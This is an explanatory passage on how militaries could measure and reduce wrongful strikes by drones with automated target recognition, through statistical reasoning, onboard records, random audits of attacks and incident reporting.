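An attack drone usually destroys its camera and computer when it hits. If it has lost its link, the operator doesn't see the impact, and if the target is behind enemy lines, nobody on the attacking side can examine the wreck, so the army may record a destroyed vehicle without learning that it was a farmer's lorry. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did partly because some drones failed to explode.

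A lack of reported errors is therefore weak evidence of reliability. If someone notices and reports only a fraction r of wrongful attacks, no reports in n attacks puts the error rate below about

3/(r·n).

If only a tenth of errors are reported (r = 0.1), 3,000 attacks without a reported error rule out only error rates above 1%, while 3,000 test trials without an error would rule out rates above 0.1%. The reported share can be even lower. If Airwars's 2020 minimum of 71 deaths was right, the American count of two included fewer than 3% of them.

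The attacks that people do examine are not typical. Video survives when the link is good, which is more likely in open country and far from jammers. If recognition also works better in those places, the recordings will make the weapon look more accurate than it is.

Investigation can change official figures considerably. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, required by Congress, that acknowledged those deaths in two attacks in Yemen in 2025. But a 2020 study cited by the Rainforest Journalism Fund found that most civilian casualty incidents since 11 September 2001 had not been investigated.

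### What records and incident reports could add

A weapon could keep the last images before an attack, the label and confidence score it assigned, its position and software version, and the time of its last contact with the operator. If the link works, it could send a short version of this record before impact. A protected recorder could survive some crashes, but it adds weight and cost, and the enemy may find it first. Encryption would make the data harder for the enemy to read, but it would also have kept investigators from reading the module in Zaporizhzhia.

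Such a record shows what the software reported about the target, which may be wrong. Someone still has to establish what the target was from a second drone's video, a site visit or local witnesses. Developers would also need records of objects that the weapon assessed but did not attack, because without them they can measure false alarms but not missed targets.

Armies could check a random sample of attacks instead of waiting for complaints. If investigators examined 300 randomly chosen attacks and found every target valid, the rule of three would put the share of wrongful attacks below about 1% for that period and region. Leaving out attacks that are hard to investigate would undo much of the benefit of random sampling, since errors may be most common among them.

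A single incident report can reveal that a recogniser mistakes a particular lorry for a rocket launcher. Every unit with the same software can then stop using it to attack rocket launchers until developers have corrected the fault. Reports of near misses, such as a false alarm that an operator rejected, are especially valuable because they reveal the fault before it kills anyone. Operators are more likely to file them if they don't expect punishment. Incident reports can give an error rate only if someone also counts the attacks without incidents.

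Warnings also have to reach the people who use the weapon. Before 2003, warnings about Patriot's software did not reach its crews. The American manual now tells testers to record unexpected outcomes, detect changes in the incoming data early, and support returning a fielded system to an earlier version. With many thousands of drones in use, this requires both staff who can read the reports and the authority to withdraw a recogniser that troops want to keep using.
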